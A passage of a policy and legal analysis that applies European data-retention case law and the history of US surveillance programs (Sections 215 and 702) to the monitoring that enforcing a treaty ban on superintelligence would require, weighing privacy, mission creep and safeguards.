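Cankaya makes the worst-case assumption that the prover is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". This is sensible for catching cheats, but it means the design has no barrier between a government and the records its own companies keep. If an American company held the woman's question, the hashes, the sealed room and the three sets of computers would stop Beijing from reading it. They would not stop an American agency from demanding the original, which the company might have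 deleted if there were no treaty.

As with Plan A's privacy promise, the foreign government would have little reason to object.

Governments could give users some protection by having an independent privacy authority own the third set of computers. Any new question would need the authority's signature, and the authority would publish every question it approved. This would limit what happens inside the sealed room, but officials could still get records from the company's own storage. Only early deletion would prevent that, so the treaty would have to set a maximum time for keeping records as well as a minimum.

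## European court rulings on keeping everyone's data

European judges have spent more than a decade deciding when governments can make companies keep records about their customers. The cases concern bulk retention, which means keeping records on everyone, suspected or not, in case someone needs them later. The records were of telephone calls and internet connections, but a government that ordered AI companies to store a year of data-center traffic would face similar objections. Most of the rulings come from the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court.

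### The test in Article 52

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, and Article 52 sets out when a government may limit those rights. The text in FRA's *Article 52*, a page from the EU's rights agency, comes to five conditions:

1. A law must authorize the measure, in terms clear enough for people to know what to expect. A minister's private request to a telephone company would not do.
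2. The measure must respect the essence of the right, so it can't leave people with a right to privacy in name only.
3. It must genuinely serve a public interest, such as catching criminals, or protect other people's rights.
4. It must be necessary. It has to help achieve the aim, and no less intrusive measure may work as well.
5. The gain must be worth the intrusion. A city could probably solve more bicycle thefts by recording everyone's movements, but a court would still reject the scheme.

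No benefit can justify destroying the essence of a right, but courts seldom find that a law has done so. They have rejected data retention laws mostly because the laws went beyond what was strictly necessary.

### From near-prohibition to graded permission

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU passed the Data Retention Directive. It required member states to make telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what people said or wrote. Each state could choose a retention period between six months and two years. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the directive, as did an Austrian province and more than 11,000 Austrians.

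In April 2014 the Court declared the directive invalid. In a press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), it called the interference with privacy "wide-ranging and particularly serious" and said it was not limited to what was strictly necessary. The directive covered practically everyone in the EU, whether or not they had any connection with crime. It set no objective limits on which officials could see the records, and did not require a judge or independent body to approve their requests. But the Court found that the directive did not violate the essence of the right to privacy, because the companies were not storing the content of communications.

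National laws remained in force, and the Court ruled on two of them in *Tele2 and Watson* (2016). Sweden required companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records for six months, but the telephone company Tele2 had stopped keeping them days after the 2014 ruling. A British law let a minister order companies to keep such records for up to a year. The judges held that EU law forbids governments to require "general and indiscriminate" retention to fight crime, even serious crime. Governments could still order companies to keep records on particular groups or areas with a link to serious crime. The police would need approval from a court or independent body before looking at those records, except in emergencies.

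That came close to a prohibition. Governments complained that the police cannot know in advance whose records they will need, since murder victims, for example, are rarely under suspicion before they are killed.

The Court softened its position in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws that made companies keep everyone's connection records for a year. It again rejected this as a routine measure against crime, but ruled that a more serious aim can justify keeping more revealing data. Governments could make companies keep every customer's name and contact details to fight any crime. To fight serious crime, they could also make companies keep everyone's IP addresses, which identify internet connections, for a limited time.

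The largest exception was for national security. A state can order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records if it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, but the government can renew it. A court or independent body must be able to check whether the threat exists, and its decision must be binding.

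Ireland then tried to widen the exception. Its courts were hearing an appeal from Graham Dwyer, who was serving a life sentence for a murder that the police had solved partly with retained telephone records. The Irish government and others argued that particularly serious crime should count as a threat to national security. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in April 2022, but it also opened what Table.Media's *Data retention* (2022) calls "some major loopholes". For instance, a government can order companies to keep the records of everyone in a district with a high crime rate, or of everyone who passes through an airport.

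Germany designed a milder law, which required companies to keep traffic records for ten weeks and location records for four, and exempted records of emails and of the websites people visited. The Court rejected this too, in *SpaceNet* (2022). A short retention period doesn't by itself make bulk retention lawful, because even a few weeks of such records can reveal where someone lives, how they spend their days and whom they know.

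### Copyright and the 2024 ruling

The next case was about illegal film sharing. Organizations working for copyright owners joined file-sharing networks and recorded the IP addresses they saw there. A French agency then known as Hadopi asked internet companies for the names behind those addresses, sent the subscribers warnings, and could refer repeat offenders to prosecutors.

All the Court's judges, who rarely sit together, allowed this on conditions in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court) of 30 April 2024* (2024). Internet companies must keep names, IP addresses and other records in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine the stored records into a profile. The agency may use the addresses only to identify suspects. If someone offends again, a court or independent body must approve before officials link their name to the titles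 they shared, since a list of films can reveal a person's religion or sexuality. An independent auditor must regularly check the agency's computer system.

The table simplifies what governments could make companies keep about every customer after this ruling.

| Records | To fight any crime | To fight serious crime | To protect national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
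| IP addresses | Yes, if stored separately from other data | Yes, for a limited time | Yes, for a limited time |
| Who contacted whom, when and from where | No | No, only for chosen people or places | Yes, during a genuine threat |

In *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), La Quadrature du Net, which lost the case, condemns the ruling as a "major U-turn" that lets officials identify people for petty purposes without asking a judge first. Rojszczak (2024) points out in *Data retention in the light of copyright infringements* that earlier cases concerned serious crime or national security. According to heise online's *Data Retention*, the European Commission and most member states also think the Court made data retention possible again. The internet industry group EuroISPA disagrees, maintaining in *Reworking data protection and data retention* (2026) that the 2024 decision changed nothing about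 blanket storage.

The critics are right that the Court made it easier for governments to require companies to keep IP addresses, which they could now do to stop people from copying films. The ruling did not do the same for records of calls and movements, but a later opinion suggests that this might be the next step. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, proposed extending the reasoning in Hadopi to all traffic and location data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Under his proposal, governments could require companies to store everyone's records for purposes much less serious than national security, if the companies kept the different categories of data strictly apart.

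Szpunar was considering a Belgian law under which companies keep such data for 12 months, according to MLex (2026). He still thought the law should fail, because it did not require real separation and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were just beginning to deliberate when it appeared.

Keeping the categories of data separate protects people less than not keeping the data at all, because the same company would hold every category and a later government could pass a law requiring it to combine them. Under the *Tele2* approach, there would be no retained data to combine for most people.

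### The human rights court in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights is a separate institution that hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its rulings also bind countries outside the EU, such as Britain. It has been more tolerant of mass collection by intelligence agencies but requires close supervision.

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures that British intelligence was tapping internet cables. The taps collected content as well as metadata, mainly from international traffic. The court held that such bulk interception can be lawful if safeguards apply from beginning to end. An independent body must authorize the operation at the start, and others must supervise it and review it afterward. Britain's system failed because a minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, the applications did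 not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval.

The court was much stricter in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to keep the content of everyone's communications for six months and the metadata for a year, and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt messages. In 2017 the authorities told Telegram to help them read the encrypted messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not without weakening encryption for everyone. Another user, Anton Podchasov, complained, and the court held that Russia had violated his right to private life. It found that giving officials general access to the content of communications without sufficient safeguards impairs the essence of that right. Russia had left the convention by then, so the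 ruling was unlikely to help Podchasov much, but it remains a precedent for other countries.

### What governments did next

Governments have complied unevenly. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that Austria and Slovenia have no general retention duty and Germany has stopped applying its own. But in Italy companies in effect keep traffic records for six years for possible use in terrorism or organized crime investigations, and the country's highest criminal court has repeatedly called this proportionate. The campaign network EDRi says that "targeted" laws in Belgium and Denmark cover almost everyone.

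France has used the national security exception extensively. One scholar cited in the briefing says that a prosecutor has continuously affirmed a threat since 1994, which makes the exception the rule. France's top courts have accepted its approach. Renewable emergency powers can therefore last for decades even when a court can end them.

The benefits of keeping everyone's records remain uncertain. Police forces could not give a 2020 study reliable figures on how often the data had decided a case. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the Strasbourg court admitted that no empirical data had shown the value of such records, but said it had "no doubt" that they could be very useful. A 2026 study of 11 EU countries reports less crime beginning a year or more after a retention law took effect, apparently because people felt watched rather than because the police caught more offenders. If so, the laws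 reduced crime through the same kind of fear that can discourage lawful activity.

Long retention periods are particularly hard to defend. According to figures that governments supplied around 2011, about 90% of the records police requested were no more than six months old, and about 70% were no more than three months old. People with access to stored records may also misuse them. An Irish police officer used the retention system to get an ex-partner's telephone records, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2025).

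The European Commission is considering a new EU-wide data retention law. It had planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by mid-year. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the Commission had not published the assessment by July, and that reservations from at least one influential country had made a proposal less certain. No proposal appears to have followed.

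The outcome could matter for AI because many governments want data-retention rules to cover far more than telephone companies. *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports that an EU discussion paper from late 2025 lists hosting, cloud storage and payment services, and that most governments favor keeping the data for at least a year. Such a law, though passed for unrelated reasons, could create many of the customer records that a government would want when enforcing an AI ban.

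### Applying the test to computing power

No European court has ruled on monitoring AI chips or training runs, so how these cases would apply to it is a matter of interpretation. If the EU banned superintelligence and passed a clear law to enforce the ban, that law would provide a legal basis, and public safety is a legitimate aim. The dispute would then be about whether the monitoring preserved the essence of the rights it restricted, whether it was necessary, and whether it struck a fair balance between those rights and public safety.

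A register of company-owned chips would probably survive a court challenge. The Luxembourg court has held that a company can rely on the rights to privacy and data protection only to the extent that its official name identifies a person. A record that a data center in Frankfurt has 20,000 chips reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on chips without knowing where they are. Companies could still argue that the register interferes with their freedom to do business.

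The result might change if the register named technicians, covered single chips in people's homes or was open to everyone. In 2022 the Court struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners, but left the registers in place. A confidential chip register with a high threshold would be much safer from legal challenge than a public one with a low threshold.

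The legality of keeping identity records for all cloud customers is less clear. The Luxembourg court treats the retention of names and addresses as one of the less serious intrusions on privacy. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the Strasbourg court also accepted a German law that made telephone companies record the identity of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. A law that required cloud companies to keep only a customer's name and address might therefore be upheld.

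The American draft rule of 2024 would have gone further. Its provisions on log-in records, which let providers keep them indefinitely, would probably be unlawful in Europe unless the government limited the period and had the records stored separately from customers' names. Classifying providers as cloud companies would not avoid this problem, because in 2020 the Court also ruled against making hosting companies keep personal data on all their users.

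Even a list containing only customers' names would have to be necessary. If a cloud company can detect large training runs by counting chips, it may need to identify only the customers with large clusters. The court's decision would probably depend on whether developers could split a dangerous run among many small accounts. If engineers showed that they could, a list of every customer would be much easier to justify.

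Keeping traffic metadata from data centers could be lawful or unlawful, depending on how detailed it is. The privacy rights might not apply at all to a meter that records how many terabytes pass between two groups of chips in an hour, because the total reveals nothing about any customer. A log of the IP address, time and length of each chatbot request is much more like the telephone records in *SpaceNet*, and that ruling would not allow a government to have even ten weeks of them kept without a threat to national security. If the judges adopt Szpunar's view, a government might still be able to keep such logs by storing the addresses separately.

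The Luxembourg court has held that when names are replaced with codes, the same data can be personal for an organization that can identify the people and not for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to do so. The EU's member governments want to write this into data protection law, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). A foreign inspector who received only hashes might therefore hold no personal data, but the company that kept the original requests would.

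Software would have to search these logs for signs of training. In 2020 the Court allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only for national security and for a limited time. It also required that the criteria be set in advance rather than learned by the system, and that a person review every positive result. A government would therefore have trouble using a self-learning detector on records about people, even though it might be the best tool for finding a hidden training run. It could use such a detector more freely on power and heat readings.

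The result would also depend on who did the copying. If the law made companies keep or analyze the logs, EU law would apply even if the purpose was national security. If an intelligence agency ran its own taps for national security and imposed no duties on the companies, the case would probably go to national courts and then Strasbourg, where the government would have a better chance under *Big Brother Watch*.

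Keeping the content of AI requests would be the hardest to defend. The Data Retention Directive left the essence of privacy intact only because it excluded content. In a 2015 case about transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, the Luxembourg court said that laws giving officials general access to the content of communications compromise that essence. People tell chatbots things that they would not put in a message to a friend, so a government would seem to have a weak case if it objected that a question to a chatbot is not a communication between two people. A duty to store every request for six months and open the files to officials would closely resemble the Russian law in *Podchasov*.

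Random sampling would give the government a better argument. If a company kept only a small daily sample for a sealed computer to check, officials would have no general access to content, and the court could go on to consider whether the checks were necessary. It would ask whether anyone could read a request after a failed check, how long the samples were kept, and whether slow cables between the chips would prevent training just as well. Following *Big Brother Watch*, it should also ask who approves each new question the sealed computer may answer.

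### Would a risk of extinction count?

Governments might try to justify the more intrusive measures by arguing that superintelligence threatens national security. The threat would be serious enough, because the Luxembourg court's definition of national security includes preventing activities that could directly threaten a country's population, which would cover activities that risk human extinction.

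It is less clear that the threat is foreseeable in the legal sense. In Dwyer, the Court said that foreseeability requires sufficiently concrete circumstances, and distinguished a threat to national security from the general and permanent risk of serious crime. MIRI argues that someone, somewhere, will probably build a superintelligence unless governments stop everyone, and that nobody can predict when. This sounds more like a general and permanent risk. A government would have a stronger case for watching the whole population if it knew of a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, or if tests showed that an existing model could help its users build a better one without human researchers.

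Supporters of a ban could reply that France does not know who will commit the next terrorist attack either. But France can cite earlier attacks, which supporters of a ban cannot do for human extinction. They might reasonably say that a rule requiring precedents is useless against a disaster that can happen only once.

Under the EU's precautionary principle, authorities can act against a danger before the scientific evidence is complete, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. In 2002, for example, an EU court upheld a ban on feeding an antibiotic to farm animals, although scientists had not proved that it made human infections harder to treat. Disagreement among AI experts might therefore not prevent a government from acting. But that case was about selling a product, so the same reasoning would support a ban on large training runs, and probably a chip register, much more easily than it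 would support keeping records on everyone who uses a chatbot.

Even if a court accepted that advanced AI threatens national security, the national-security exception would allow a government to keep only traffic and location records, not content, and only under temporary orders. MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades. A government could keep renewing the order, as France has, but each time the reviewing court would have to ask whether keeping everyone's records was strictly necessary to find a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The court should find that it was not if officials could detect the run by counting the chips.

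## How American surveillance powers outgrew their purpose after 2001

European courts have mostly judged surveillance laws by what the laws permit. For two American laws, leaks, court rulings and official statistics also provide good evidence of how officials used them. One let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect telephone records on millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The other was aimed at foreigners abroad, but the FBI searched the data collected under it for information about Americans. People who worry that the monitoring under an AI ban would spread often have such programs in mind.

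### Telephone records under Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a company to hand over business records. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. After a 2006 amendment, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. Most readers would take this to cover one suspect's telephone bills or one hotel's register.

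The NSA had been collecting call records in bulk since late 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the court let it continue under Section 215. The government's argument went roughly like this:

1. Terrorists use telephones, and the records of their calls are mixed in with everyone else's.
2. Analysts find unknown accomplices by following calls from a known number, and they can't tell in advance which calls they will need.
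3. They therefore need all the records, so all the records are relevant.

This argument would make almost any large dataset relevant if it might contain a few useful records. A government enforcing an AI ban could use the same argument to demand every cloud customer's log-ins, because it would not know which accounts belonged to a developer who had split up a training run.

The NSA received the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said, and kept the records for five years. An analyst could start a search only from a number she had reason to link to terrorism, but she could then follow the calls for three steps, to the suspect's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone had 75 contacts, the last step alone would reach 75³, or about 420,000 telephone numbers.

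The NSA broke even this rule for almost three years. In 2009 it admitted to the court that it had checked each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard.

The public found out about the program in June 2013, when The Guardian published a court order to Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Three months earlier, a senator had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. The court did not issue a full opinion explaining why the program was legal until August 2013, seven years after it first approved it.

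In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, published its review of the program. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without it. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The dissenters thought the program was legal and that their colleagues undervalued it, for example as a way to rule out accomplices inside the country.

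In May 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with the majority about the law. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Under the Act, telephone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could get only those within two steps of a particular suspect.

In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had received under the new law, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold, and it shut down the replacement system the following year. The board later reported that the system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. Section 215 expired in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it.

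The NSA program covered more people than its purpose justified. It was not clearly mission creep in the strict sense, because the agency seems to have used the records mainly to look for terrorists, as promised. Enforcing an AI ban could lead to similarly broad collection if officials decided they needed records on everyone to find one hidden computing cluster.

### Searching foreigners' messages for Americans

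Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The surveillance court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, but not the individual targets. The number of targets rose from about 203,000 in 2020 to about 350,000 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and an earlier edition.

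When an American writes to a surveillance target, the message also goes into the database. The FBI receives the messages of only about 3% of targets, those connected with its own national security investigations. But its agents can search those messages for an American's name, telephone number or email address without a warrant. Until 2024, they could do this even when they were only looking for evidence of an ordinary crime.

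| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans | What affected the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 1.9 million searches for possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign; new rules from June |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the new rules |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress wrote the rules into law in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The figures exaggerate how many Americans the FBI searched for, because they count search terms and one person may have several. Also, if an agent runs fifty searches together and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty.

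Even leaving out the hacking investigation, the FBI made roughly a million searches in 2021 and almost 90% fewer in 2022. One of the main changes was to a software setting. Agents' searches had automatically included the Section 702 data, but from the summer of 2021 agents had to choose to include it, as ODNI explains. Many of the earlier searches were therefore probably accidental. The FBI also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for searches about politicians and journalists.

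Other searches were deliberate. In an April 2022 opinion, released in May 2023, the surveillance court described more than 278,000 improper searches, according to McBrien (2023). The FBI had searched for information about crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that foreigners were trying to influence it. According to the Cato Institute, the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough link to foreign influence to justify a search.

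FBI officials blamed a misunderstanding between their staff and government lawyers about the rules, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). This may explain many careless searches, but it is hard to see how anyone could have thought all 19,000 donors were connected to foreign spies. No public evidence suggests that the FBI used the donors' messages against them. The donors did lose some privacy, and some might have hesitated to donate again if they had known.

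Section 702 has produced much better results than the telephone program. American officials say it contributed to the killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022 and to investigations of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. For that reason, few of its critics want to abolish it. Most want agents to get a warrant before they search the collected data for an American's communications.

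### More companies and more purposes

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act restricted the FBI's searches but let the government demand help from many more companies.

The surveillance court and its appeals court had ruled that an unnamed company did not have to cooperate, because it was not the kind of communications provider the law described. The New York Times reported that the dispute was about data centers for cloud computing. Congress responded by adding to the definition any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and some other places. Read literally, the new definition could cover an office landlord or someone who repairs routers. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the kind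 of company in the court case, but that promise is not in the law. Goitein (2026), a prominent critic at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the act covers a "dizzying range" of companies.

The law already lets the government demand a targeted foreigner's messages from companies that run data centers, the same sites inspectors would visit under an AI ban. A national register of data centers would give intelligence agencies a list of companies to approach, though the agencies would still need a foreign target and a permitted purpose.

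The permitted purposes have grown as well. The 2024 act added international trafficking in drugs such as opioids and cocaine to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the government's first plan for using this power because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not protect Americans well enough. It approved a corrected version in April. The law also lets agencies search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A person's visa could therefore be affected by a message someone else wrote, which was collected because the writer knew a diplomat.

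This is mission creep in the strict sense, although Congress voted for it openly. Congress could add illegal AI training to the definition just as easily. That might be a sensible way to find a secret foreign project, but any foreign engineer who seemed to know about one could then become a target.

### Why Section 702 expired in 2026

Section 702's two-year renewal was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed a ten-day extension three days before the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and later postponed the date to June 12. The House voted 235 to 191 for a bill that would have renewed the law until 2029 and barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up that bill. The House then rejected a three-week extension, 218 to 198, and Section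 702 expired.

Most Democrats refused to extend the law after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Their refusal, rather than the warrant dispute, was the main obstacle. They feared that Pulte would use the data for political purposes, according to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*. Many of them had accepted the same power in 2024, when someone else would be using it. An AI ban meant to last for decades would likewise be enforced by many officials whom its authors never had in mind.

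Collection continued after the law lapsed because court orders issued under it remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had approved another year in March, and those orders run out on March 17, 2027. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

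Supporters now hope to restore the law by attaching it to the annual defense bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Negotiators had not settled the matter by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program, has urged Republicans to act before January because the new Democratic majorities would demand a very different law.

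### Did people censor themselves?

Snowden's disclosures let researchers measure how people react when they learn about surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, published the best-known study, *Chilling Effects*, in 2016. He counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He estimated the trend before the disclosures began in June 2013 and checked whether visits departed from it afterward.

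Visits to Wikipedia articles on more sensitive subjects had been rising, but they immediately fell by nearly 30% and then kept declining. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern, so the cause was probably not a general change in how people used Wikipedia.

The study's monthly totals don't show who stopped reading or why, and many readers of the English Wikipedia live outside the United States. Some of the fall may also have been interest returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The drop of nearly 30% is therefore better evidence that an effect existed than of its exact size.

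Other research supports the general finding. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that after June 2013 people in several countries made fewer Google searches for terms that might get them in trouble with the American government. In a survey published the same year by the free-speech group PEN, 16% of more than 500 American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the Google study does not have that problem.

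The Wikipedia readers were doing something legal, and there had been no news of anyone being imprisoned for reading about car bombs. An AI researcher under MIRI's treaty would have more to fear, because she might be on a list and could face severe penalties. According to Penney's later work, described in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, uncertainty and authority are among the things that strengthen a chilling effect, and a vague research ban would involve both. These studies can't be used to estimate how many researchers would change subject, though, because it is much easier to give up reading an encyclopedia article than to give up a career.

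### How the powers spread

Secrecy was essential to the growth of the telephone program. The text of Section 215 was public, but the court had approved the government's interpretation in secret, so nobody outside could challenge it. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, remarks that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden. An AI treaty could easily have the same problem. Governments might classify the tests they use to recognize a forbidden training run, to prevent anyone from designing a run to pass them. Honest developers could not then find out what the law prohibited.

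Vague wording let the government expand both programs. "Relevant" came to include everyone's telephone calls, and "service provider" now includes companies that provide no communications service. The broad definition of a chemical weapon similarly let prosecutors charge Carol Anne Bond. In a ban on advanced AI, words such as "precursor" and "materially" would create the same danger, while a limit set as a fixed number of operations would be much harder to stretch.

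Stored data also tends to be reused, because searching it takes little effort and seems harmless to the people doing it. A search of Section 702 data does not collect anything new, as ODNI points out, but the person searching is looking for a particular American in messages that the government gathered for another reason. Some reuse even helps the person concerned. In 2025 the FBI made 1,081 searches purely for evidence of a crime, all to meet its duties in litigation, which include giving defendants evidence in their favor. A register of AI chips would also attract reasonable requests for reuse, for instance from a court dividing a bankrupt company's property.

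Renewal deadlines make it harder to take a power away. Legislators who want to change a program have to risk ending it, and its supporters can wait until the last week or attach the renewal to a bill that legislators are unwilling to reject. The pressure would be greater under an AI ban, since its supporters would argue that a lapse of even a few weeks could let someone train a superintelligence.

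### Which safeguards worked

The surveillance court caught many violations, but mostly because the agencies had reported them. It also kept approving the programs, even in the 2022 opinion, where it complained of a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries," according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023). Ordinary courts were tougher but slow. The appeals court ruled against the telephone program nine years after the program moved to Section 215, and could do so only because of the leak. More recently, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that warrantless FBI searches for one resident's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors keep the evidence, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*.

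Expiry dates limited surveillance powers better than their reputation suggests. Section 215 had just expired when Congress revived it without bulk collection in June 2015, and it expired again in 2020 without a repeal. Surveillance under Section 702 continues for nine months after the law's expiry, but the government now has to ask Congress to restore the power. For an AI ban, legislators could let the inspectors' powers to collect personal records expire every few years while making the limit on training permanent. A missed renewal would then weaken enforcement without making superintelligence legal.

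Public statistics made the FBI's searches a political issue. ODNI began publishing the numbers in 2022, two years before the law required the bureau to report them. FBI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) claims 98.9% compliance among the searches that government lawyers reviewed. But in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to a WIRED report quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Searches that nobody logged would be missing from both the compliance rate and the yearly totals. The government's own deadline for releasing the ruling passed in September.

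The oversight board, the most useful safeguard in 2014, may now be the weakest. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a five-seat board that needs three for most official actions. A judge ruled the removals illegal, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board still published a report that September, which found that the intelligence agencies had correctly updated their privacy procedures. The finding may be right, but it would have carried more weight from a full board whose members could dissent, as two did in 2014. An oversight board for an AI ban would need members who cannot be dismissed by the government it supervises.

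### What the record can predict

These two programs are famous for having gone wrong, so they are not a fair sample of government monitoring. International inspectors have visited chemical plants and nuclear sites for decades, and safety inspectors have visited mines for longer. Apart from exceptions such as the spying in Iraq, there is little sign that governments used those visits for repression. Even Section 702 did not become a general police database. The FBI reports that from 2023 to 2025 its criminal division opened no investigations based on Section 702 data into Americans who posed no threat to national security.

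Several differences probably explain why the inspections stayed within bounds. A mine's owner knows about the inspector, can hire a lawyer and can complain. The inspector's notes are mostly about equipment, whereas the NSA's records were about people who didn't know it had them. A public law requiring companies to register their chips would be much more like mine inspection. Secret files on researchers, or stored chatbot conversations, would be more like Section 702, where the American record supports Krier's complaint that governments design such systems to catch cheats and not to prevent abuse. European experience also supports his complaint, since France ended up using internet records against people who shared films.

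Censorship is harder to predict from this evidence. Neither program let officials forbid anyone to say or read anything, and visits to Wikipedia fell without a government order. A treaty that banned teaching and publishing certain methods would be censorship from its first day, so the objection to it doesn't depend on mission creep. If a ban restricted only chips and training, the record suggests that some people who thought officials were watching them would censor themselves, and perhaps that officials would be tempted to search the files for political opponents.

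The record provides even less evidence about state control of computing. The NSA could see whom people called, but it had no power to disconnect their phones. An agency that licensed training runs or could switch off chips would have that kind of power. Evidence about how governments use such powers would have to come from licensing and export control, where officials not only track who has something but also decide who may have it.
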